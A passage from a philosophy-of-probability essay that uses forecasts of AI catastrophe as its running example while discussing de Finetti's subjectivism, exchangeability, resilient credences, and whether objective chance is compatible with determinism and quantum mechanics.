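Suppose a forecaster thinks 10 cents is a fair price for the catastrophe ticket and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. Someone can buy both from her for 90 cents. Exactly one will pay out, so she will lose 10 cents whatever happens. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, sets out the proof by Ramsey and de Finetti that a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if her prices obey the probability axioms. Subjectivists call credences that pass this test coherent.

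Coherence is a weak requirement that both the 1% and the 50% forecaster can meet. But subjectivists also expect people to use what they know. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes". De Finetti thought that every probability judgement has an objective component, the known facts, and a subjective one, the opinion about unknown facts that a person forms from them. He had his students give probabilities for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

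De Finetti argues, in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, that the facts alone can't determine a probability. Symmetries and frequencies are useful aids, but somebody has to judge which ones matter. Jeffrey illustrates this with birth records, in which about 49% of births are girls. He defines an artificial class that contains girls born before 2101 and boys born from then on, so 49% of recorded births also belong to this class. Someone who read probabilities straight off the records would give a 49% probability that the first child born in 2101 will be a girl, and also 49% that the child will belong to the artificial class, which means being a boy. The two probabilities add up to 98%, when they should add up to 100%.

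Nobody would make this mistake, but avoiding it requires judging which frequency is relevant. Forecasters of AI catastrophe make the same kind of judgement when they choose precedents, but they don't all make it the same way.

### Projecting uncertainty onto the world

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990) gives the name Mind Projection Fallacy to the error that de Finetti had described. People commit it when they mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or when they don't know what determines an event and conclude that nothing does. Jaynes points out that one could write a hundred deterministic computer programs whose output looked like random clicks from a detector. A researcher who saw only the clicks would have almost no chance of discovering the rule that produced them, and might claim that there wasn't one.

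Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, took up the idea in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008). He imagines a machine that flips a coin and gets heads half the time. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine and predicts each flip with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky says there is no real probability of heads, because your 50% and the robot's estimate reflect different information.

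The example shows only that some probabilities depend on information, which nobody disputes. A propensity theorist can say that you and the robot both have credences and that the coin also has a chance, which may be 0 or 1 by the time the coin leaves the machine.

If probability is in the mind, it doesn't follow that you could improve your odds in a lottery by changing your mind, which is another common worry. Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) explains that when you work out the probability of winning, you are thinking about lottery balls, not about your brain. If you somehow edited your credence to 90%, you would be badly wrong about the balls, judged by your present beliefs.

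### Spiegelhalter, Gelman and Costa

David Spiegelhalter's essay, which Nature published in December 2024 and Scientific American reprinted, is the fullest recent statement of the view for general readers. You can compare a forecaster's prediction of tomorrow's temperature with the true value, but there is no true percentage to compare with her 70% probability of rain, since it either rains or doesn't.

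Spiegelhalter makes an exception for the quantum world, though he thinks it has a negligible influence on everyday events. That is a separate claim and needs its own test. He also allows something like objective probabilities for gas molecules, the inheritance of genes, and a few well-controlled, repeatable processes such as roulette wheels and shuffled cards. Everywhere else, including in models of catastrophes, he thinks probabilities don't estimate a true quantity.

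He argues that they can still be useful. In a trial of the steroid dexamethasone with more than 6,000 COVID-19 patients, the calculated probability of seeing so large a benefit among those on ventilators if the drug had no effect was 0.0001. The calculation assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same probability of surviving for 28 days. Neither assumption was true, but the effect was so strong that more realistic assumptions would hardly have changed the conclusion, and the treatment saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

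The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, replies that the same is true of straight lines and angles. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the ground isn't perfectly flat. Lines, angles and probabilities all belong to mathematical models, and Gelman sees no reason to single out probability.

But measuring an angle seems different from estimating a probability. Someone who measures the corner of a field as 60 degrees is approximating a fact about the field, and surveyors with better instruments will get closer to it. If a probability of 7% described today's world in the same way, realists about chance would be right.

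Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects to the claim at the end of Spiegelhalter's essay that it is often useful to act as if probability existed. Costa thinks this turns probability into a convenient fiction. For de Finetti, credences are real, and they must obey the probability axioms to be coherent. He denied only that nature contains probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures.

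This is a fair correction to anyone who knows only de Finetti's slogan, but it is a little unfair to Spiegelhalter, whose "as if" is about objective chances and comes from one of de Finetti's theorems. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, also reads de Finetti as an instrumentalist, so the label is in dispute.

### How exchangeable beliefs imitate unknown chances

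Statisticians often speak of estimating an unknown chance, such as a bent coin's chance of landing heads. De Finetti showed that they can do the same calculations without believing that such a chance exists. His theorem is about exchangeable credences. Your credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if you think every ordering of the same results is equally probable, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads.

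Exchangeability is different from independence. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* that if you regard the tosses as independent, even a hundred heads in a row won't change what you expect next. With exchangeable credences, you can learn from the results.

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches a proof, which goes roughly as follows.

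1. Suppose the series will run to $N$ tosses, of which $K$ land heads. You don't know $K$, but for any given $K$, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the heads and tails equally probable.
2. Given $K$, the first few tosses are therefore like balls drawn blindly from an urn that holds $N$ balls, $K$ of them marked "heads", when nobody puts any back.
3. If the urn is large, removing a few balls barely changes the mixture. With five heads in ten tosses, the probability that the first two both land heads is $\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.222$. With 500 in 1,000, it is about 0.2497. As $N$ grows, it approaches 0.25, the value for two independent tosses of a fair coin. In general, if $\theta$ is the proportion of heads, the probability of a particular sequence of $h$ heads and $t$ tails approaches $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$.
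4. You don't know $\theta$ either, so you average over its possible values, weighting each by your credence in it:

$$P(\text{sequence}) = \int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^t \, d\mu(\theta).$$

Here $\mu$ describes how you spread your credence over the possible long-run proportions. Someone who believed in chances would write the same formula but call $\theta$ the coin's unknown chance of heads. De Finetti needed only the judgement that order doesn't matter and the assumption that the series could go on indefinitely.

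The second assumption is essential. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both. Red-blue and blue-red are equally probable, so your credences are exchangeable, but red-red and blue-blue are impossible. No fixed chance of red, known or unknown, could make both of those outcomes impossible.

Now suppose you spread your credence evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and the first three tosses land heads. The probability of three heads was $\int_0^1 \theta^3 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{4}$, and the probability of four was $\int_0^1 \theta^4 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{5}$. Your credence that the next toss will land heads should therefore be

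$$\frac{1/5}{1/4} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

It started at 1/2 and rose to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same calculation gives $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

Someone else might start much more confident that the coin is nearly fair, as if she had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails. After three heads, her credence in a fourth is only 53/103, or about 51%. But if 700 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, she will be at 68% and you will be at 70%, and more tosses will bring you closer still. Subjectivists can therefore explain, without mentioning chance, why people who see a lot of the same data end up with nearly the same probability.

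The theorem also explains why results are evidence about $\theta$, which propensity theorists have to assume. Schwarz compares a basic physical chance to a dial that God sets separately from the results. For de Finetti, credences about $\theta$ just summarise credences about the tosses, rather than describing such a dial, which is why the tosses bear on them.

It is less clear why anyone's credences should be exchangeable. Schwarz notes that if heads and tails have alternated for 16 tosses, we would expect the pattern to continue, but exchangeable credences don't depend on the order of the outcomes. He suggests that people rely on exchangeability because their minds are limited. Fifty tosses have more than a quadrillion possible sequences, and nobody could store a credence for each, but two numbers can describe a suitable distribution over $\theta$.

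### Why the theorem doesn't help with a single event

For a single toss, the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \theta \, d\mu(\theta),$$

which is just the average of the supposed chances. Compare someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.5 with someone who has no idea and spreads her credence evenly from 0 to 1.

| Credence in | Certain of 0.5 | Even spread from 0 to 1 |
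|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the first two tosses | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Heads on the fourth toss, after three heads | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two people differ only about series of tosses. AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event, so only the first row has a counterpart. A forecaster who was certain that its chance was 0.5 and one who was completely uncertain between 0 and 1 would give the same forecast, 0.5.

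The theorem therefore doesn't justify treating a forecast of AI catastrophe as an estimate of an unknown chance. A single event can come in only one order, so any credence in it is trivially exchangeable, and we can't recover a distribution over chances from that credence. The earlier forecaster reached 0.162 by dividing her credence among chances of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9, but certainty that the chance was 0.162 would have produced the same forecast.

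To place AI catastrophe in a series, such as accidents involving AI, a forecaster would have to think it made no difference whether an accident involved a chatbot in 2024 or a system running power grids in 2090, and hardly anyone thinks that.

Subjectivists can still make sense of a forecaster who gives a 1% probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is easy to control, 99% if it is hard, and 50% overall. To them, the 1% and 99% are also credences, the ones she would have if she learned how hard AI is to control. That is an engineering question, and she can be uncertain about it without supposing that the catastrophe has an objective chance.

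### The objection from radioactive decay

Radium is a much harder case for subjectivists. Every physicist who knows the data gives a radium atom a probability of about 4.2% of decaying within a century, and it seems absurd to say that radium had no half-life until there were physicists. Schwarz thinks a strict follower of de Finetti must deny that radium atoms have a half-life.

Physicists agree because they have exchangeable credences about similar atoms and have seen enormous numbers of decays. But people who toss coins converge on 50% as well, and that number seems less objective than the 4.2%. Subjectivists explain the difference using an idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). They say that the 4.2% is more resilient, in the sense familiar from Lewis's coin.

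One can measure a credence's resilience by subtracting from 1 the largest change that any evidence in a chosen set would produce. The set has to exclude evidence that reveals the outcome. With the coin-flipping machine, hearing the robot's prediction would move your credence in heads from 50% to 90% or 10%, so its resilience is 0.6. The forecaster who is unsure whether AI is easy to control would move from 50% to 1% or 99%, so her credence has a resilience of 0.51. The 4.2% for the radium atom has a resilience close to 1, because learning the atom's age, its location or what its neighbours have done makes practically no difference to it.

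According to this reply, what physicists call a chance is just an extremely resilient credence. Schwarz develops a similar idea so that subjectivists can talk about chances in the ordinary way. When someone says that a coin is biased towards heads, she expresses an expectation that it will land heads more often than tails, and individual results won't change that expectation. She can also consistently believe that radium's half-life would be the same whatever anyone thought about it. But Schwarz still regards the reality of chances as an illusion produced by the way our brains store information.

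A realist will ask which evidence counts. If it is only the evidence people have, a credence can be resilient because they are ignorant. Before anyone understood the mechanics of coins, the 50% may have seemed as unshakeable as the 4.2% does now. If the evidence includes every fact about the atom and its surroundings up to the present, known or unknown, then a credence's resilience depends on what those facts are. The realist can then say that nothing shifts the 4.2% because nothing about the atom today settles when it will decay, and that this is what she meant by saying it has a chance.

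Jaynes would answer that no experiment can show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. That is correct, but physicists accept many theories that no experiment could prove, and a theory that includes chances could be the best one available. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni lean towards thinking that chances don't exist, but in the discussion below their essay they accept that de Finetti's theorem doesn't rule chances out, and that some versions of quantum mechanics, such as GRW, make chance a basic part of the world.

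Realists can use exchangeability too. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, derive the Principal Principle by combining exchangeable credences with laws of nature that permit only random histories, roughly those without any pattern that a computer program could exploit.

The realist seems to have the better argument about radium, but that argument doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, where informed people disagree widely and a single surprising experiment could change their minds. Someone can accept chances for atoms and still think, as Spiegelhalter does, that forecasts of catastrophes have no true probability to match.

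### What the two forecasters disagree about

The forecasters can disagree about what to expect even if 1% and 50% only describe two states of mind, which may seem to conflict no more than two people's different heights. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which you think a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-hundred-million probability of winning and its owner, who started with very odd credences, thinks the probability is 90%. You could each attach your background assumptions to your number and agree that both calculations were correct, but you would still expect him to lose.

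In the same way, subjectivists say that the forecasters disagree about the catastrophe, not about each other's minds or a hidden chance. They differ over how strongly to expect it, and so over what to do. If the $1 ticket costs 25 cents, the 50% forecaster will want to buy it, expecting to gain 25 cents on average, and the 1% forecaster will want to sell it, expecting to gain 24. They probably also disagree about particular facts, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, and evidence could settle some of those disagreements.

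If the two forecasters share all their evidence and still say 1% and 50%, subjectivists disagree about whether either has made a mistake. According to Costa, Jaynes held that rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities. On Jaynes's view, at least one forecaster has made a mistake, and there is a correct number for the information they share, though it isn't a chance and will change when they learn more. De Finetti would allow that both may be reasonable.

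Jaynes's answer appeals more to anyone who hopes for a correct probability, but it requires a rule for turning evidence about companies, governments and experimental AI systems into a single number, and nobody has such a rule. If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said 1% will have been closer to the truth. Yudkowsky agrees that some starting credences are better than others in this sense, but nobody can know in advance which ones.

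## Whether chance is compatible with determinism

Strict subjectivists can ignore the question of determinism, because a person can have a credence of 7% whether or not the future is settled. Anyone who believes in objective chances has to answer it. If the present state of the world and the laws of nature already settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, then perhaps today's chance of catastrophe is 0 or 1, and any estimate in between is wrong. Incompatibilists accept this conclusion. Compatibilists think an event can have a chance of 7% even if its outcome is settled.

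### A deterministic world that looks random

An imaginary deterministic world has a single number between 0 and 1 as its state. Every second the number doubles and loses its whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.2 because 1.2 loses its 1. The inhabitants can observe only the number's first binary digit, which is 0 if the number is below one half and 1 otherwise.

If the world starts at 0.3, its first six states are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and the record is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Nothing random has happened, because doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. The record therefore lists the binary digits of the starting number, and someone who knew that number exactly could give the thousandth entry in advance.

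Now spread probability evenly over all possible starting numbers. Those with 0 as their first digit fill the lower half of the range, those that begin 00 fill the lowest quarter, and each further digit cuts every interval in half again. A record of $n$ digits therefore corresponds to an interval of length $1/2^n$, and

$$P(\text{next digit is } 1 \mid \text{first } n \text{ digits}) = \frac{1/2^{\,n+1}}{1/2^{\,n}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

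The digits behave exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin, so studying the record never helps the inhabitants predict the next one. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, use a closely related model to argue that there can be chance in deterministic worlds.

The calculation assumes a uniform distribution over starting numbers. As with the roulette wheel, other smooth distributions give almost the same result for later digits. If the density rises steadily from 0 at one end of the range to 2 at the other, the $n$th digit is 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}$. That is 75% for the first digit but only 50.05% for the tenth. But some very uneven distributions give every digit an independent 70% probability of being 1. The record would then look like tosses of a biased coin, even though the doubling rule is the same. Whether the digits are fair therefore depends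 on the distribution as well as the rule, and compatibilists disagree about where the distribution comes from. For example, Gallow would take it from reasonable initial credences, while a best-system theorist would take it from the best summary of events.

### The argument that every chance is 0 or 1

Let $A$ be the proposition that the thousandth digit is 1, and suppose $A$ is true. Let $H$ be the complete history of the doubling world up to now, including the exact number, and let $L$ be the doubling rule, which is that world's law. The incompatibilist argues as follows.

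1. The world is deterministic, so $H$ and $L$ together entail $A$.
2. A reasonable person who was certain of $H$ and $L$ would therefore have a credence of 1 in $A$.
3. $H$ is admissible evidence because it concerns only the past and present. $L$ is admissible because it is a law. If both are admissible, so is their combination.
4. The Principal Principle therefore applies to someone who knows $H$ and $L$. If the chance of $A$ is $x$, her credence in $A$ should be $x$.
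5. Her credence is 1, so $x$ is 1. If $A$ had been false, the same reasoning would have given 0.

The argument holds for any event, so $A$ can be AI catastrophe by 2100, with $H$ and $L$ as the history and laws of our world. If our world is deterministic, the chance of catastrophe is therefore already 0 or 1.

*Deterministic Chance* (Glynn, 2010) quotes a 1986 postscript in which Lewis says of reconciling chance with determinism that "it can't be done." Lewis thought that if a coin's chance of landing heads is 0 or 1, it can't also be 50%. He didn't conclude that real coins have no chances. In 1980 he had called coin tossing a genuine chance process, partly because air resistance depends on chemical bonds that form and break at random between the coin and the air. The coin example doesn't show how much such randomness affects large events.

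### Schaffer's test

Many functions obey the probability axioms, but Schaffer (2007) argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that only a function with the right connections to six other concepts should be called "chance". He thinks a chance between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world would lack three of these connections.

| Connection | What it requires | Could a 50% chance meet it in a deterministic world, according to Schaffer? |
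|---|---|---|
| Credence | Someone who knows the chance should match it, whatever admissible evidence she has | No |
| Possibility | If an event has a positive chance, it happens in some possible world with the same history and laws | No |
| Laws | The history and the laws together entail the chance | No |
| Future | Only future events have chances between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Intrinsicness | Exact duplicates of a situation have the same chances | Yes |
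| Causation | A chance that helps explain how a cause led to its effect concerns an event between the two | Yes |

The numbered argument covers the connection between chance and credence. The connection with possibility also fails. If the thousandth digit is 0, no possible world with the same starting number and rule has a 1 in that place, so a 50% chance of a 1 would be a chance of something that can't happen. The connection with laws fails because the rule and the starting number entail the digit itself and don't entail the number 0.5. List and Pivato think the connection with the future fails too, if an event counts as future only when the past leaves it open.

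Schaffer concludes that if determinism is true, only a function that assigns every event 0 or 1 can fill the role of chance. Any other probability then measures somebody's ignorance.

Glynn replies that this function has trouble with causation. Most people think causes usually make their effects more probable. Suppose a cyberattack causes a blackout in a deterministic world. If all chances are 0 or 1, the attack had a chance of 1 just before it happened. To find the chance of a blackout without the attack, we would have to divide by the chance of no attack, which is 0, so no cause in a deterministic world could raise the chance of anything. Glynn admits that his formulation is contentious, and Schaffer could explain causation in terms of what would have happened without the attack instead of chance. This reply is therefore weaker than those that address the three failures directly.

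### Whether the complete past is fair evidence

Hoefer rejects the third step of the argument. If the complete past and the laws entail the outcome, they are evidence about it directly and not just through its chance, so Hoefer counts them together as inadmissible. Someone who knew both would be like someone with a reliable crystal ball, and should ignore the chance because she has better evidence.

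Lewis had already left some room for this reply by saying that historical facts are admissible only "as a rule", because the past might contain seers who knew how later coin tosses would land. In a deterministic world, the exact present state provides as much information about later tosses as a perfect seer would.

Hoefer also denies that chances change with time. He says that if a fair coin landed tails at noon yesterday, its chance of heads on that toss is still 1/2, because the chance belongs to that kind of toss. We ignore the 1/2 because we know the result. If an outcome can have a chance of 1/2 after the toss, it can also have that chance before the toss, even if the result is already determined.

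It is hard to say how much evidence one may exclude. An expert panel's median forecast failed to count as a chance because a reader who learned of a flaw in a safety technique would depart from the forecast. If she could exclude the flaw as inadmissible evidence, the median would count as a chance. Hoefer can draw the line fairly naturally for roulette, where the players don't know the exact speed of the wheel and do no better over many spins than the chances allow. The line is harder to draw for AI catastrophe. Suppose researchers discover next year that a common training method reliably produces dangerous systems. Their discovery could be evidence about today's chance, or it could be so informative about the outcome that it resembles a look into the crystal ball. We can't use Hoefer's definition of admissibility to decide which unless we already know what the chance is and what setup it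 belongs to.

### Adding a distribution to deterministic laws

Loewer's *Determinism and Chance* (2001) starts from what he calls the paradox of deterministic probabilities. Classical physics explains why ice melts in warm water by showing that melting is overwhelmingly probable. If its laws are deterministic and determinism rules out objective chance, this probability only measures our ignorance of the molecules. But ice would melt whatever anyone knew about it, so it is hard to see how our ignorance could explain the melting.

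Incompatibilists can ask what an objective probability would describe if the laws and the starting state already entail every physical fact. Loewer answers that it describes a feature of the best system. Lewis had assumed that chances come only from laws about how one state leads to later ones, but Loewer sees no reason for this restriction. On his view, a probability distribution over starting states, like the one in the Mentaculus, can belong to a deterministic best system because it makes the system more informative. The probabilities that follow from it are then chances.

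Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, gives a more general reason to include some such distribution. Nobody measures the exact state of a real system, so a theory that applied only to exact states would give no expectations about experiments, and no experiment could confirm it. Ismael concludes that any testable theory, deterministic or not, needs a measure over possible states.

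Schaffer objects that combining the deterministic laws with the exact starting state gives a better system. That system entails every detail of history, so probabilities would add nothing. Hoefer points out that this objection depends on how much complexity the exact state adds, which Lewis never explained. The state might count as infinitely complex or as a single proposition.

The doubling world suggests an answer. Its exact starting number contains every digit that will ever appear in the record, so stating the number usually means writing out all the results. A complete list like this lost to the 0.5 system in the world of 10,000 coin tosses. The uniform distribution takes only one short sentence to state. But if the doubling world started at exactly 0.3, one short sentence would give the whole record, and the best system would include that sentence instead of a distribution. Loewer's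 chances therefore depend on our universe having started in a state with no comparably short description.

Glynn adds that even the exact starting state entails only what happens to each particular plant, not what generally happens when plants of one sort breed with plants of another. Countless arrangements of particles can make up a plant of the same sort, so a theory about particles contains no simple rule for such crosses.

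If Loewer is right, a chance of 50% can follow from the laws, as Schaffer's test requires. But that chance doesn't satisfy the Principal Principle if the exact state counts as admissible evidence, because someone who knew that state should ignore the 50%. Loewer's solution works for people who know only large-scale facts such as temperature, so it needs either Hoefer's reply or a reason to treat such knowledge as special.

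### One chance for each level of description

Glynn thinks the conflict between chance and determinism arises because people assume that an event has only one chance at a time. Suppose someone crosses two pea plants that each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant. Mendel's laws of heredity give a $\frac{3}{4}$ chance that the offspring will have round peas and a $\frac{1}{4}$ chance that they will be green, so the chance of round green peas is $\frac{3}{16}$. If physics is deterministic, the exact state of the particles gives the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1.

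Glynn accepts both chances. An event can have different chances on Monday and Tuesday without contradiction, and he thinks it can also have one chance at the level of genetics and another at the level of particles. Schaffer's requirements then apply within each level. The laws of genetics entail a 0.1875 chance of round green peas and leave that outcome possible. Someone who knows only those laws and the history should have a credence of 0.1875 in it.

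Glynn also asks us to suppose that physics contains a minute amount of randomness, so that the plant will have round green peas unless an extremely improbable quantum event occurs. Mendel's chance of 0.8125 for some other result would then satisfy Schaffer's possibility requirement. If the randomness were removed, that chance would have to drop from 0.8125 to 0, though nothing in genetics would have changed. An incompatibilist should reply that the 0.8125 was never a chance, because the real chance is tiny with the randomness and 0 without it. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a little randomness in physics isn't enough to make the familiar probabilities of genetics and gambling real chances.

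List and Pivato separate the levels more strictly. At the exact level of the doubling world, a history is a series of numbers, and each number has only one possible successor. At the level of the record, a history is a series of 0s and 1s, and either digit can come next after any record so far. The record is therefore indeterministic at its own level, although it depends entirely on a deterministic process. The record's complete past can count as admissible because it leaves the next digit open. List and Pivato consider it a category mistake to ask for the record-level chance of a digit given the exact number, because record-level probabilities aren't defined for exact numbers.

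They offer a test to separate chance from ignorance at each level. A probability is only a credence if it would become 0 or 1 once you knew the complete history at that level. Suppose detectives think it one-third probable that Jones committed a murder. The complete human history up to now would settle whether he did, so the one-third is a credence. The same history wouldn't settle whether a pickpocket will strike at the railway station tomorrow, so that probability can reflect a chance.

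Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues against a similar view about free will, Christian List's view that people can do otherwise at the level of human action even if physics is deterministic. Gebharter gives a simple probabilistic model, based on assumptions he thinks List must accept, in which physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible. If his argument works for choices, List and Pivato would have to explain why it doesn't also apply to dice and digits.

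They argue against the view that real chance requires randomness at the lowest level. They prove that any indeterministic system could arise from a finer deterministic one. For example, a hidden book could contain the whole future, with a clock determining which line comes next. Events would look random but follow the book exactly. They also prove the converse, that any deterministic system could arise from a finer indeterministic one, so levels could alternate forever with no lowest one. If chance required randomness at every finer level, no experiment could show that even a radium atom has a chance of decaying. An incompatibilist can answer that scientists reject hypotheses as contrived as the hidden book all the time. But the proofs show that randomness at one level doesn't logically require randomness below it.

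### Which level gives the true probability?

If every level has its own chance, there are many chances. Suppose the doubling world starts at 0.45, whose first three binary digits are 0, 1 and 1. With a uniform distribution, the chance that the third digit will be 1 depends on how we describe the start.

| Description of the starting number | Chance that the third digit is 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% |
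| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | 41.7% |
| Exactly 0.45 | 100% |

All four descriptions are true. AI catastrophe could likewise have a chance of 7% given the state of the world's governments and economies, 12% if we add every company's safety practices, and 60% if we add the inner workings of every AI model. If physics is deterministic, the chance given the position of every particle would be 0% or 100%. The forecasters who said 1% and 50% might each be right relative to some description, in which case asking who is closer to the true probability means asking which description to use.

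List and Pivato can reply that there is no further question. A sleeping passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are objective, and neither is her true speed. They accept that people may choose a level because of their own interests or limited knowledge, but say that the facts about chance at that level don't depend on those reasons. This defends the claim that chances are objective, but not that an event has only one. Even a single level may not determine a single chance, because List and Pivato admit that the records in their model are compatible with many sets of chances besides the fair-coin values, which they call the most natural.

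Choosing the most detailed description instead would make every chance in a deterministic world 0 or 1. Someone who knows that the number lies between 0.3 and 0.5 should prefer 62.5% to the 50% based only on its being below 0.5, and the most detailed description gives the exact number, which makes the chance 0 or 1. Glynn concedes that a person who knew all the laws and history of a deterministic world should plausibly follow this chance rather than Mendel's. If the true chance is the one that would guide belief best, then the incompatibilist is right that such a world has only chances of 0 and 1. We could avoid this by choosing the most detailed description that people could obtain, but then a better measuring instrument could change the chance of catastrophe without changing anything that affects whether the catastrophe happens.

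The best reply is to count only levels that have their own laws. Glynn ties each level to a science with laws relating the properties it studies, and no science studies numbers between 0.3 and 0.6. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List similarly argues that we should believe in things like markets and the weather because our best explanations need them. Glynn also thinks that climatology, geology and the study of industry describe parts of a single level, since none of them can explain climate change alone. By the same reasoning, AI research, economics and political science would share a level, and its laws would determine the chance of AI catastrophe.

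This would eliminate most of the competing numbers. However, Mendel supported his laws with experiments on 29,000 pea plants, while nobody has found probabilistic laws for the development of whole civilisations. Without such laws, there is no particular level at which 7% could be the true chance.

### Deterministic quantum mechanics

Physicists haven't settled whether the world is deterministic, because some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others are not. In textbook quantum mechanics and in GRW, quantum states sometimes collapse at random. In Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, particles always have exact positions and a quantum wave determines how they move. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, since every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality.

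Loewer explains that Bohmian mechanics recovers the standard predictions by adding a probability distribution over the particles' starting positions. In this theory, a radium atom's 4.2% probability of decaying within a century has the same kind of source as the fair digits in the doubling world. If incompatibilists are right, the 4.2% is a chance under GRW but not under Bohmian mechanics, and we can't find out which theory is true by measuring how quickly radium decays.

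Loewer points out that in Bohmian mechanics, someone who matches her credences to the theory's probability distribution can't learn more about the particles than the usual quantum uncertainty allows. This limit gives a physical reason to prefer one level of description for atoms. Nobody has found a similar limit for facts about companies and AI models, where more investigation can usually produce better evidence.

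The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam suggests another way for a deterministic world to look random. The laws might constrain all of history at once, rather than letting the past fix the future. For example, they might require that half of all measurements of a certain kind give a particular result. The past wouldn't determine any single result, but the laws as a whole could still allow only one complete history. The apparent 50% chance would then come from a constraint on frequencies. This could explain radium's steady decay without any single-case chances. An event that happens only once has no frequency between 0 and 1 to constrain, so a 7% probability of AI catastrophe would have to follow from constraints on many smaller events.

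## How much of the coming decades physics leaves open

If basic physics is indeterministic, as it is in GRW, even an incompatibilist can accept that a radium atom's chance of decaying in a given period is between 0 and 1. It doesn't follow that AI catastrophe has a middling chance. If quantum randomness rarely changes large events, history is nearly deterministic, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is probably already close to 0 or 1. That would fit David Spiegelhalter's remark in Scientific American that quantum randomness seems to have "negligible influence" on everyday events. Whether he is right depends on how fast tiny disturbances grow and how long they have to grow.

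### From molecules to a tossed coin

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue almost the opposite in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*. They claim that every successful practical use of probability depends on quantum randomness, and support this with a calculation about colliding balls.

Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum. There is therefore always some uncertainty, $\Delta b$, about how far off-centre it will strike the next ball. A slightly different point of impact sends the ball off at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as it travels. If the balls have radius $r$ and travel a distance $l$ between collisions, the uncertainty after $n$ collisions is about

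$$\Delta b_n = \Delta b\left(1 + \frac{2l}{r}\right)^n.$$

Once this reaches $r$, quantum mechanics leaves open which ball comes next.

| System | Uncertainty at the first collision | Growth per collision | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | $3.4 \times 10^{-18}$ m | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiards | $5.1 \times 10^{-17}$ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Water molecules | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ m | 4.6 times | 0.6 |
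| Air molecules | $2.9 \times 10^{-9}$ m | 4,250 times | below 0 |

For billiards, the uncertainty starts at a small fraction of the width of a proton and grows 70-fold with each collision, so after eight collisions it is about 3 cm, the radius of a ball. Real billiard balls slow down, and few make eight collisions in a row with a metre between each. The formula breaks down for air because a molecule's uncertainty is already 18 times its radius before it hits anything. Air molecules also never stop, and each collides about a billion times a second.

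Albrecht and Phillips trace the roughly one-millisecond variation in the timing of human nerve signals to molecules jostling in water, and they calculate how it affects a coin toss. They assume that the hand moves at 5 m/s, that the flip adds another 5 m/s, and that the tosser's timing is uncertain at both the toss and the catch. The time in the air then varies by about 0.7 milliseconds. They calculate that a coin 1 cm across spins at about 640 turns a second, so its final position varies by roughly half a turn. This brings the chance of heads within about a percentage point of 50%, however the toss begins.

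But real coins spin much more slowly. *Can one hear the fate of a coin* reports about 55 turns a second for one person's tosses of US quarters, and cites earlier measurements of 36 to 40 for half-dollars. At those rates, the same timing error amounts to only 0.03 or 0.04 of a turn. The result changes every half turn, so the error would change it in only about one toss in 20. Other sources of variation, such as the force of the thumb, could add to this. Still, the estimate doesn't show that a coin's chance of heads is near 50% at the moment someone starts to toss it. The chance might well be near 50% a day earlier, when much more would be open, including when the toss takes place.

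Amplification can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photon striking a chaotic pendulum. Friction may damp the photon's effect before it grows, and the effect shrinks if the photon arrives while neighbouring motions are converging. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Chaos* mentions another argument, from Michael Berry, that contact with the surroundings stops chaos from amplifying quantum indeterminacy. Such contact destroys interference between a large object's possible states but doesn't select one of them, and in a theory with random collapses that selection is still random.

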